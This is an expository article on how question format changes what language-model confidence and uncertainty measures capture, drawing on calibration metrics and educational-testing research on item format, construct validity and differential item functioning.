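# How question format changes what measures of language-model uncertainty capture

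## What the uncertainty measures are and what they are supposed to measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Wrong answers read as fluently as right ones, so researchers have looked for numerical measures that could distinguish them. This field is called uncertainty quantification. A hospital might use such a measure to decide which answers a doctor has to check, and an automated system might use it to decide when not to answer.

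Measures of a model's uncertainty can come from its token probabilities, a percentage it writes next to its answer, repeated answers to the same question, or its internal activations. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) notes that studies frequently treat these measures as interchangeable. Question format also differs. An exam-style test gives the model four options and takes a letter as the answer, a person typing into a chat window gives no options, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether a confidence of 0.8 means the same thing in all three cases depends on how each number is produced.

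### One question in three formats

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024), published at OpenAI, presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows a language model answering this question with "Geoffrey Hinton" at 93% confidence.

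In the open-ended format, the model gets only the question. In the multiple-choice format, it gets the same wording plus lettered options, such as (A) Geoffrey Hinton, (B) Michio Sugeno, (C) John Hopfield and (D) Teuvo Kohonen. The three wrong options are called distractors. SimpleQA has no distractors, so Chhikara had GPT-4o-mini write three for every question, with instructions to keep them plausible and match the type of the answer (a date for a date). Two versions of a question that differ only in whether the options appear are called stem-equivalent. The third format asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. This can be done with or without options; here the model reasons and then gives a free answer.

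### How each measure produces its number

**Token confidence** uses the probabilities that the model already computes for the next token. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the next token should be a letter. Suppose the model gives A 0.36, B 0.27, C 0.18 and D 0.09, with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that match no option. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.90, gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The model picks A, Hinton, with a token confidence of 0.40.

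A free answer takes several tokens. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write the confidence in an answer **s** to a question *x* as the product of its token probabilities:

$$C(x,\mathbf{s})=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i},x)$$

If "Geoffrey Hinton" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.99 and 0.90, their product is 0.18. The product penalizes long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.56. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses six summaries, including the probabilities of the least likely token, the first token and the last. Depending on the summary, the same answer to the same question can therefore have a token confidence from 0.18 to 0.90, even if the format doesn't change.

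When the model writes reasoning *r* before its answer, the formula becomes $p(\mathbf{s}\mid x,r)$. If the reasoning ends with "so it must have been Hinton", the name that follows will have a probability near 1, even if other answers were also likely before the reasoning began. The overall probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, $p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(\mathbf{s}\mid x,r)$, but token confidence uses only $p(\mathbf{s}\mid x,r)$ for the reasoning it did write.

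**Stated confidence** requires almost no computation. The prompt asks for a best guess and a percentage, and a script extracts the percentage, so the 93% stated for Hinton becomes 0.93. The multiple-choice version yields a letter and a percentage. In the reasoning version, the percentage comes last, so the model produces it with the whole argument in its context. When stated confidence is compared with token confidence, what Kim and Kang call the alignment rule requires both scores, and the label that marks the answer right or wrong, to refer to the same answer by the same model, so a token confidence for Sugeno can't be compared with a stated confidence for Hinton.

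A measure's name is an unreliable guide to what it measures. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" means the probabilities of the digits in the confidence statement. Suppose the model is about to write a confidence beginning "0.", and gives probability 0.7 to the digit 9, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. The method takes the midpoint of each digit's range, such as 0.95 for 9, and computes the weighted average: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.89. This is stated confidence at a finer resolution, and the calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer "Geoffrey Hinton".

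*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced **P(True)**. The model sees the question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the researcher reads the probability of (A). In the open-ended version, the proposed answer is the model's own answer, "Geoffrey Hinton". With four options, the researcher can check each name separately, and the results need not add up to 1; Hinton might get 0.6 and Sugeno 0.5. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher can submit either the name alone or the full written solution. Kadavath and colleagues submitted the solution for mathematics problems. P(True) always turns the question into a two-option multiple-choice item, so effects specific to choosing between lettered options can influence it even when the answer being judged was free text.

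**Sampling agreement** needs only the model's output. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times, with random token selection switched on, and recorded how often the most frequent answer came back. If "Geoffrey Hinton" comes back 55 times, the agreement is 0.55. Multiple-choice letters are easy to count, but with free text somebody has to decide whether "Hinton" and "Geoffrey E. Hinton" are the same answer. Wei and colleagues compared strings, which can count them as two. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread, and calls the result semantic entropy. When a model reasons before answering, researchers usually compare only the final answers, so two runs that reach Hinton by incompatible arguments count as agreement. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning often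 stays varied and self-contradictory when the outcomes converge.

A **hidden-state probe** uses a model's internal state instead of its output. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers at every token, called the hidden state *h*. The probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, that turns *h* into a number between 0 and 1. A researcher fits its weights on questions whose outcomes are already known. Ghosh and colleagues read *h* at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. In the multiple-choice version, that token comes after the options, so *h* can carry information about them; in the open-ended version, only the question precedes it. When the model reasons before answering, the researcher has to choose whether to read *h* before or after the reasoning.

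What the probe learns depends on its training labels. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question, and a question with 20 right answers entered the training data 20 times as "known" and 10 times as "unknown". They call the probe's output P(IK), the probability that "I know". Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question and labelled a question inconsistent if its semantic entropy was above the median for its group. Both probes read the same place in the model, but their labels can conflict. If a model answered the Rosenblatt question with "Geoffrey Hinton" every time, Kadavath's scheme would label the question "unknown" and Ghosh's would label it "consistent".

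### Uncertainty, confidence and being right

Lin and colleagues draw a line that much of the literature skips. Uncertainty, $U(x)$, belongs to a question: it describes how widely the model's possible answers spread. Confidence, $C(x,\mathbf{s})$, belongs to a question together with one answer. The standard measure of spread is entropy,

$$U(x)=-\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)\,\log p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$$

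The entropy of the four option probabilities above (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. Entropy has one value for the whole question, while confidence has a value for each option, such as 0.40 for Hinton and 0.30 for Sugeno.

The chance of being correct differs from both uncertainty and confidence. A single answer is either right or wrong ("Geoffrey Hinton" is wrong), so this chance can be measured only by counting the correct answers among many. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which the three quantities differ. A model is asked to name a composite integer (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. If it picks evenly at random, it has the highest possible uncertainty and gives each number a probability of only 0.01, yet it is right about three times in four. The model that always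 answers "Geoffrey Hinton" has no uncertainty and full confidence, but it is never right.

Papers differ on whether they distinguish uncertainty from confidence. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, for simplicity, and reports that a large part of the field does the same. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as spread, which has no correct value to check it against, and confidence as a belief about correctness, which one can check. They also found that 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed test their scores against correctness. So in practice most "uncertainty" measures are judged as measures of confidence, whatever their formulas describe.

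Some evidence suggests that question format affects whether stated uncertainty about the question or stated confidence in the answer better matches accuracy. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to state both numbers, with definitions in the prompt. Uncertainty about the question matched accuracy better on open-ended questions, while confidence in the answer matched it better on multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that listed options allow elimination, which helps a model judge one choice. That is plausible, but the two formats came from different question sets (TriviaQA and HotpotQA against ComparisonQA, for instance), so the subject matter may account for part of the difference.

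### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

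AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. The Brier score, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$, is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

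Now take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three ways of scoring them.

| Confidence scores | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for five answers (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 for the six right answers, 0.91 for the four wrong ones | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The scores of 0.99 and 0.91 separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took them at face value would trust four wrong answers. The Brier score penalizes both faults because it equals calibration error minus resolution (how far accuracy in each bin departs from overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. The constant score has zero resolution. The mixed score in the middle row has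 a resolution of 0.04, and its Brier score is lower than the constant's by exactly that amount.

Nearly constant scores also occur in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures on the 842 test items that had all three, all from small Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). In nine of the ten groups of questions, recalibrated stated confidence never went above 0.50. It had a good ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. The models all come from one family and none exceeds 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to larger systems, though the arithmetic behind them still applies.

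One can therefore often lower ECE without improving a score's ability to rank answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) converts SimpleQA to four options and rescales the model's probabilities with a single temperature, chosen on 1,000 questions to minimize ECE, on the assumption that AUROC stays fixed. Any increasing transformation of the confidence score itself leaves AUROC exactly unchanged, but temperature scaling with four options does so only approximately, because the new top probability also depends on how the rest is spread. For example, at a temperature of one half, a question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and almost nothing elsewhere keeps its top probability of 0.50, while one with 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 rises to about 0.73 and then ranks above the first.

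### Construct validity

None of these metrics establishes what a score measures. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of it. A construct is the unobserved property, such as anxiety or, here, confidence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model testing in a review of 445 benchmarks, of which 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Its recommendations include checking how much constraints on the answer format affect the results.

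The two most important kinds of evidence here are convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same property agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that a measure does not track properties it shouldn't. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and their probe. Recalibrating within each group of questions raised it to 0.83, but they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the groups, since both scores are lower on harder groups. The discriminant evidence was not much better. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, a classifier that saw only the words of the question predicted inconsistency about as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe was informative, so the probe may be detecting the question's topic at that layer.

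*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. Question format could easily cause the same kind of mismatch.

### Three claims of sameness

People who compare scores across formats may be claiming any of three things, and the claims need different evidence.

One claim is that the scores are equal across formats, so that a confidence of 0.7 implies the same accuracy with or without options and a single cut-off works for both. This is a demanding claim, and it can fail even between two measures within one format. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on ten-option questions, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same items. Between formats, the chance of guessing correctly also differs. Suppose a model recalls the Rosenblatt laureate with probability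 *k* and otherwise guesses, choosing evenly among any options given and having no chance of being right without them. Its chance of being right is *k* with a blank and $k+(1-k)/4$ with four options. For *k* = 0.2, these are 0.20 and 0.40, so perfectly calibrated scores for the two formats would have to differ by a factor of two.

A weaker claim is that questions keep the same order, so that a question that gets more confidence than another with options also gets more without them. The guessing model satisfies this claim, since a question with *k* = 0.6 scores higher than one with a lower *k* both without options (0.60) and with them (0.70). Testing the claim requires stem-equivalent questions and a rank correlation. Similar AUROCs are not enough, because two scores can separate right from wrong answers equally well and still order the questions differently. The correctness labels can also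 change between formats, since a model that writes "Hinton" in the blank may pick Sugeno from the list. Noise also limits how high the correlation can be. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, stated confidence for the same questions and answers correlated at only 0.63 between two runs. If the measure is that reliable in each format, the observed correlation would be about 0.63 even if the formats matched perfectly apart from noise.

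The remaining claim is that both scores reflect the same underlying property. They don't have to be equal to do so, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. A shared order doesn't prove the claim, because the general difficulty of a question could raise or lower two quite different scores together. If the three distractors in the Rosenblatt question were replaced with novelists, a model could become nearly certain of Sugeno by elimination, even with *k* close to zero. The multiple-choice score would then measure skill at ruling out novelists. Detecting this requires holding the property constant and checking whether the format still changes the score. Psychometricians call the absence of such a change measurement invariance, and *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) names differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, as the classical way to check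 for it item by item.

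## What educational testing found about item format

Multiple-choice questions came into mass use with the US Army's intelligence tests in the First World War. They are cheap to administer and a machine can mark them, so they spread to university exams and driving tests. They can also save a lot of testing time. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, quote an analysis of an American chemistry examination in which an average student would need about 20 times as long on essays as on multiple-choice questions to get an equally precise score.

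Critics of multiple-choice tests objected that picking an answer takes only recognition, while writing one takes recall, an unprompted search of memory. If those are separate abilities, an examiner who drops written answers to save money changes what the test measures. Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods*, calls this the question of trait equivalence, or whether the convergent and discriminant evidence is strong enough to treat scores from different methods as indicators of one trait.

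### Difficulty and ranking

In *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022) asked 142 adults 72 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of Sweden?" Some people saw a given question with four options, some with a blank, and some with a blank and a hint, such as the first letter of the answer. The reported odds ratios imply that a typical participant got a typical question right about 55% of the time with options, 32% with a hint and 21% with only a blank. Guessing explains only part of the gap between 21% and 55%, because someone who knew 21% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would get only 41% right.

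This difference in difficulty doesn't show that the formats measure different abilities. If removing the options lowers everyone's score by 30 points, both versions still rank people in the same order. Equal difficulty wouldn't show that the formats measure the same ability either, since two tests with the same average can rank people in completely different ways. Goecke and colleagues therefore treat averages and rankings as separate questions. In their second study, 300 people answered 24 questions in each format. The researchers modeled how the scores varied together and found no sign that the format changed the ability being measured.

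### Traub and Fisher's test of equivalence

An older experiment gives the idea of equivalence an exact form. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, asked whether tests with identical content measure the same attribute once one allows for differences in noise and scale. In symbols, a person with level *T* of the attribute gets the scores

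$$X_1=a_1+b_1T+e_1,\qquad X_2=a_2+b_2T+e_2$$

The constants *a* allow one format to be harder, the factors *b* allow the scales to differ, and the terms *e* are noise. The two tests are equivalent because the same *T* appears in both equations.

Traub and Fisher took two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items and put each set into three formats: open-ended ("constructed-response" in psychometrics), standard multiple-choice, and Coombs multiple-choice, in which test takers cross out the options they believe are wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders.

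In mathematics, no comparison ruled out equivalence between the formats. In verbal comprehension, the open-ended version differed from both multiple-choice versions, which matched each other. Traub and Fisher also ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many tests. It gave two major factors, mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and three minor ones, only one of which looked even weakly like a format factor. The experiment also included tests of recall and recognition memory, following directions and risk-taking, but these didn't correlate with the minor factors as expected. Traub and Fisher therefore found a format difference in verbal comprehension but couldn't identify what it consisted of. There may also have been a small difference in mathematics, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 199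 students.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Psychometricians can work out how far noise lowers the correlation between two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that doesn't come from noise. If the two reliabilities are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, so one estimates the correlation between the underlying attributes by dividing the observed correlation *r* by that ceiling:

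$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r_1r_2}}$$

Suppose the two formats correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.75. The ceiling on the observed correlation is √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67, and dividing 0.45 by that ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.67. The formats have more in common than the raw correlation suggests, but they are still far from equivalent. The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities are. With reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the same 0.45 would become 0.82, and with the original reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.70 would become an impossible 1.04.

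A format's reliability also depends on who takes the test. Schult and Sparfeldt analyzed data from 119,413 children who took PIRLS, an international reading test for fourth-graders. The multiple-choice items measured average readers more precisely, and the open-ended items measured weak and strong readers more precisely. A single reliability figure for a format therefore applies only to a particular mix of students.

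In 2003 Michael Rodriguez pooled correlations between scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions from many studies. Schult and Sparfeldt report that the average correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same stem, or question wording. When the stems differ, a student may know the material behind one question but not the other, which lowers the correlation even if format has no effect. A review of medical examinations, *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, notes that scores on different content correlate poorly even when the format is the same. Earlier comparisons therefore probably attributed some effects of content to format.

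All these correlations compare people's total scores over many questions. Research on a language model's confidence usually compares questions within one model, so the human result may not carry over. If adding answer options made half the questions on a test much easier for everyone and barely affected the rest, the ranking of people could stay the same while the ranking of questions by difficulty changed substantially.

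### One ability or two

Real exams seldom ask the same question in both multiple-choice and free-response form. In *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991) used the American Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which has questions of both kinds. They compared a model in which one ability underlies all the questions with a model that has a separate ability for each format. The two-ability model always fits at least as well, because it reduces to the simpler one when its two abilities correlate perfectly, so it has to fit enough better to justify the extra complexity. In each of two random halves of the sample, the single-ability model explained the data most economically.

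An earlier version of the study, *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (1990), offers two explanations for the single factor. The two kinds of question may call on overlapping processes, or a one-year course may give students little chance to become good at one skill and not the other. If the second explanation is right, the single factor reflects how the students learned as much as it reflects the questions, and people with more varied training might show two factors.

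Results from other examinations were mixed. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, analysed the computer science and chemistry examinations and found that the free-response sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. In one of the later studies that Schult and Sparfeldt cite, a two-factor model fitted better, with correlations between the format factors from 0.74 to 0.94. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016) worked with ten Advanced Placement examinations in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* and still called the structure of mixed-format tests "equivocal". The case for equivalence is strongest for questions with identical stems and weakens as the tasks become less alike.

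### Differential item functioning

A correlation over a whole population can hide a format effect that helps one group and hurts another. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference in the chance of a right answer between people from different groups who have the same level of the ability. With θ for the ability and *G* for the group, an item without DIF satisfies

$$P(Y=1\mid\theta,G)=P(Y=1\mid\theta)$$

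A group can do worse on an item that has no DIF because its members have less of the ability being tested. Suppose two schools have 120 students each, and the students are matched by total test score. For simplicity, School 1 gets the same results on both items.

| Total score | School 1, either item | School 2, first item | School 2, second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 of 40 right (40%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
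| High | 64 of 80 right (80%) | 32 of 40 right (80%) | 28 of 40 right (70%) |
| All students | 80 of 120 right (67%) | 64 of 120 right (53%) | 52 of 120 right (43%) |

School 2 is 13 points behind School 1 on the first item, but only because more of its students are low scorers. Students with the same total score do equally well at both schools, so the item shows no DIF. On the second item, School 2's students are ten points behind School 1's even when their total scores are the same, so that item does show DIF.

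The Mantel-Haenszel method turns this comparison into one number. At each score level *k*, let $R_{1k}$ and $W_{1k}$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in School 1, $R_{2k}$ and $W_{2k}$ the same for School 2, and $N_k$ the number of students. The common odds ratio is

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{MH}}=\frac{\sum_k R_{1k}W_{2k}/N_k}{\sum_k W_{1k}R_{2k}/N_k}$$

The ratio α is exactly 1 for the first item. For the second it is (16 × 56 + 64 × 12)/(24 × 24 + 16 × 28) = 1.63, since both levels have 120 students and $N_k$ cancels. At the same total score, the odds of a right answer are 1.63 times as high in School 1. The Educational Testing Service, which runs many American examinations, converts the ratio to −2.35 ln α and by convention treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible. The second item's value is −1.14, which is outside that range.

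Logistic regression does the same job with the total score *S* as a continuous variable:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1S+\beta_2G+\beta_3SG$$

The test compares this model's fit with that of a model without the last two terms. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero but $\beta_3$ does not, one group has the same advantage at every level (uniform DIF). If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as the score rises. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss a reversal because it averages over the levels, which lets opposite effects cancel.

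Both methods can miss a disadvantage shared by every item, because the matching score normally comes from the test itself. If every item put School 2 at the same disadvantage, its totals would fall too, and the matched students would look equal. Mazzeo, Schmitt and Bleistein (1993) may have encountered this problem in *Sex-Related Performance Differences*. They started from the observation that women do better relative to men on open-ended tests than on multiple-choice ones. Unequal reliability didn't explain the differences on the four Advanced Placement examinations they studied. Removing the multiple-choice items with substantial DIF barely changed the gap between men and women on those sections. An advantage shared by all the multiple-choice items would produce that result, but so would a real difference in what the section measures.

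### Format and gender in PISA

To detect a shift shared by a whole format, one needs both formats in the same test. Shear (2023), in *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats*, used PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds in reading and mathematics. The data covered 680,165 students in 35 countries over three rounds (2009, 2012 and 2015), and about 45% of the items were multiple-choice. Each PISA student answers only a fraction of the items, which makes the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression methods hard to apply. Shear instead used a model from item response theory, which estimates each student's ability from whichever items the student received:

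$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1F+\beta_2C+\beta_3FC+\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here *F* is −1 for boys and 1 for girls, *C* is 1 for an open-ended item and 0 for a multiple-choice one, η is the student's ability and ε is the part of the item's difficulty that its format doesn't explain. The model separates the difference in difficulty between formats, $\beta_2$, from any advantage the open-ended format gives girls relative to boys, $\beta_3$. Dividing $2\beta_3$ by the standard deviation of ability gives the effect size.

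In the United States, the effect averaged 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.11 in reading. Across all 35 countries, the averages were 0.07 and 0.16. Open-ended items favoured girls in all 105 reading estimates (35 countries in three rounds) and in 98 of the 105 mathematics estimates. Girls led boys in reading by about 0.34 standard deviations in PISA 2015, so a change of format could move that gap by nearly half. A routine check of single items would not have flagged the effect, because in the American data open-ended items favoured girls by an average of only 0.05 on the log-odds scale and multiple-choice items favoured boys by 0.06, while the Educational Testing Service's limit corresponds to about 0.43.

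An effect of this size is consistent with Rodriguez's correlations near 1. If two formats measured exactly the same ability, but one raised girls' scores and lowered boys' scores by 0.08 standard deviations each, the correlation between the formats would still be 0.997. A near-perfect correlation is therefore poor evidence that format affects every group equally.

The cause of this effect is still unclear. Shear still found it after controlling for item difficulty, content and type. Boys skipped more of the open-ended questions than girls did, but replacing skipped answers with the most common response made the effect smaller only in reading. The questions in the two formats had different stems, so unmeasured differences between them could still be responsible. If open-ended questions require a skill that the test should cover, the girls' advantage on them reflects a real difference in that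 skill, and the DIF is not bias.

### What to match on

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis depends on the variable used to match test-takers by ability. Hamilton (1999), in *Detecting Gender-Based Differential Item Functioning on a Constructed-Response Science Test*, had trouble finding one for a test from a national survey of American 12th-graders. Hamilton says the main difficulty with many open-ended tests is the lack of a reliable and appropriate measure of ability. Such tests often have few questions, so their total scores are noisy. A longer multiple-choice test is more reliable but may measure a different ability.

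Matching students on a noisy score can leave the groups with different true levels on average. If the score *X* has reliability ρ and a group has the average $\mu_G$, the best estimate of a student's true level is $\rho X+(1-\rho)\mu_G$, which lies closer to the group's average than the score does. If two students have the same score but come from groups whose averages are 10 points apart, then at a reliability of 0.60 their expected true levels differ by 4 points, and that difference can look like DIF. The same problem arises when matching language-model answers on "true" uncertainty.

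Hamilton tried several combinations of matching variables and also interviewed students who had done the items. One item showed a large male advantage and contributed to the gender difference in total scores. On both the survey's multiple-choice test and the open-ended one, gender differences were largest for items that involved visualization and knowledge from outside school. In this case, the content of the items explained more of the differences than their format did.

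### People's confidence in different formats

The studies so far scored answers, but research on how sure people are of their answers has also found format effects, some of them large. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments comparing two-choice questions with confidence intervals. On a two-choice question, a person picks an answer and says how likely it is to be right. For a confidence interval, the person gives a range that should contain the true number with a stated probability. People showed little general overconfidence on the two-choice questions but pronounced overconfidence in their intervals. In research of this kind, intervals that people call 90% certain contain the right answer less than half the time.

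Random error in people's judgments makes some common analyses show overconfidence that grows with question difficulty, even without any psychological bias. Klayman and colleagues designed their methods to exclude this statistical artefact, and found that overconfidence still varied with the subject of the questions but no longer with their difficulty. Any general claim about how overconfident people are needs to specify how they were asked.

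McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001), in *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks*, kept the statements fixed and changed only the format, which makes their design the closest human counterpart to stem-equivalent questions. Even a perfectly consistent person has to give different numbers in the two formats. If you are 80% sure that statement A is true and 40% sure of an unrelated statement B, and then learn, as in a forced-choice question, that exactly one of them is true, two cases remain. Either A is true and B false, which had probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or B is true and A false, which had probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Your confidence in A should rise to 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and your confidence in B should fall to 14%.

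In two experiments, the correct formula described people's answers poorly because they gave too little weight to the competing statement. In the first, 78 students received 25 pairs of confidence values and imagined that these were their own. In the second, 100 students rated 60 real statements singly and then again in 30 pairs. With the weight that best fitted one group in the first experiment, the example gives 83% for A and 24% for B, which add up to 107%. The other group had a one-line instruction to make each pair add up to 100%, and a simple average described its answers best. In the example, confidence in A becomes 70%, the mean of 80% and 60% (the chance that B is false). The instruction therefore lowered confidence in A when it should have gone up.

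Format also affects how closely confidence tracks performance. In *Assessment Format Matters*, 150 undergraduates assessed their own performance on the multiple-choice and open-ended sections of a real exam. They scored higher and rated themselves higher on the multiple-choice section, and they overestimated themselves by similar amounts on both. But their self-assessments tracked their performance much more closely on the open-ended section. This relationship is across students, so it doesn't show whether each student knew which of their answers were wrong. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* reports less overestimation with open answers (0.07 against 0.27 for multiple-choice), but the open answers concerned whole texts and the multiple-choice questions concerned single statements, so the material could account for the gap.

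In *Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts*, Steiner, van Loon and colleagues (2019) review earlier experiments in which university students were better at judging whether their answers were right when they had recalled them than when they had recognized them. They explain that people who have to retrieve an answer notice how easily it comes, and an answer that comes easily is more likely to be right. When choosing from a list, people can rely on how familiar each option seems, but a wrong option can seem familiar too. In one of the reviewed experiments, children answered questions about a short video. They were more confident when right than when wrong on open questions, such as how the boys got to a farmhouse, but at least as confident when wrong on misleading questions, such as "The boys came by car to the farmhouse, right?"

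## How listed options and letter choices change confidence

People judge their own answers differently when they can see the listed options, and so do language models. In models, part of this effect is arithmetic, so we can calculate it before running any experiment.

### Sharing probability among fewer answers

Suppose a model answers the Rosenblatt question freely. It gives "Geoffrey Hinton" a probability of 0.30 and three other names 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.60 goes to names outside this group. If only these four names count, one divides each probability by their total, 0.40, and Hinton's share becomes 0.75:

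$$q_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in \text{options}}p_j},\qquad \frac{0.30}{0.30+0.05+0.03+0.02}=0.75$$

This step, called renormalization, adds no knowledge about the award. Both numbers can be well calibrated, because 0.30 is the chance that Hinton won and 0.75 is that chance given that one of these four people won.

Hinton's renormalized share depends on the distractors. If the name with probability 0.02 is replaced by one with 0.25, his share drops from 0.75 to 0.48. Renormalization can also reverse the order of two questions by confidence. If the model gives the four listed answers to another question probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, its top answer is more probable than Hinton in the open-ended format (0.50 against 0.30) but less probable with options (0.50 against 0.75). The largest of four shares also can't be below 0.25, while a free answer can have a probability of 0.01.

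A model that reads a list of options computes new probabilities for the letters instead of performing this division, and these may or may not resemble the renormalized ones. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) does perform the division, so it helps isolate the effect of renormalization. It turns each candidate answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran", adds up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens, and normalizes over the candidates. The model scores each sentence separately, without the other options in its input, so neither comparison between options nor a bias toward certain letters can affect the scores.

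For some types of fact, the paper had 60 candidate answers per question and drew smaller sets from them to vary the number of distractors. Average confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options increased. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so the calibration error shrank. The pattern was weaker in larger models. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and the error grew. Beyond 15 to 20 options, the larger models' calibration stopped improving. The paper's summary, that calibration improves with more options, therefore fits small models best.

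Kissling and colleagues also compared two datasets with similar numbers of options. On the first, with five options, gpt2-large had an accuracy of 49.0% and a calibration error of 0.33. On the second, with four options, opt-6.7b, which has about eight times as many parameters, had an accuracy of 49.3% and an error of 0.32. With the first dataset's full lists of options, opt-6.7b had an error of only 0.15. It is hard to interpret a calibration error without knowing the number of options.

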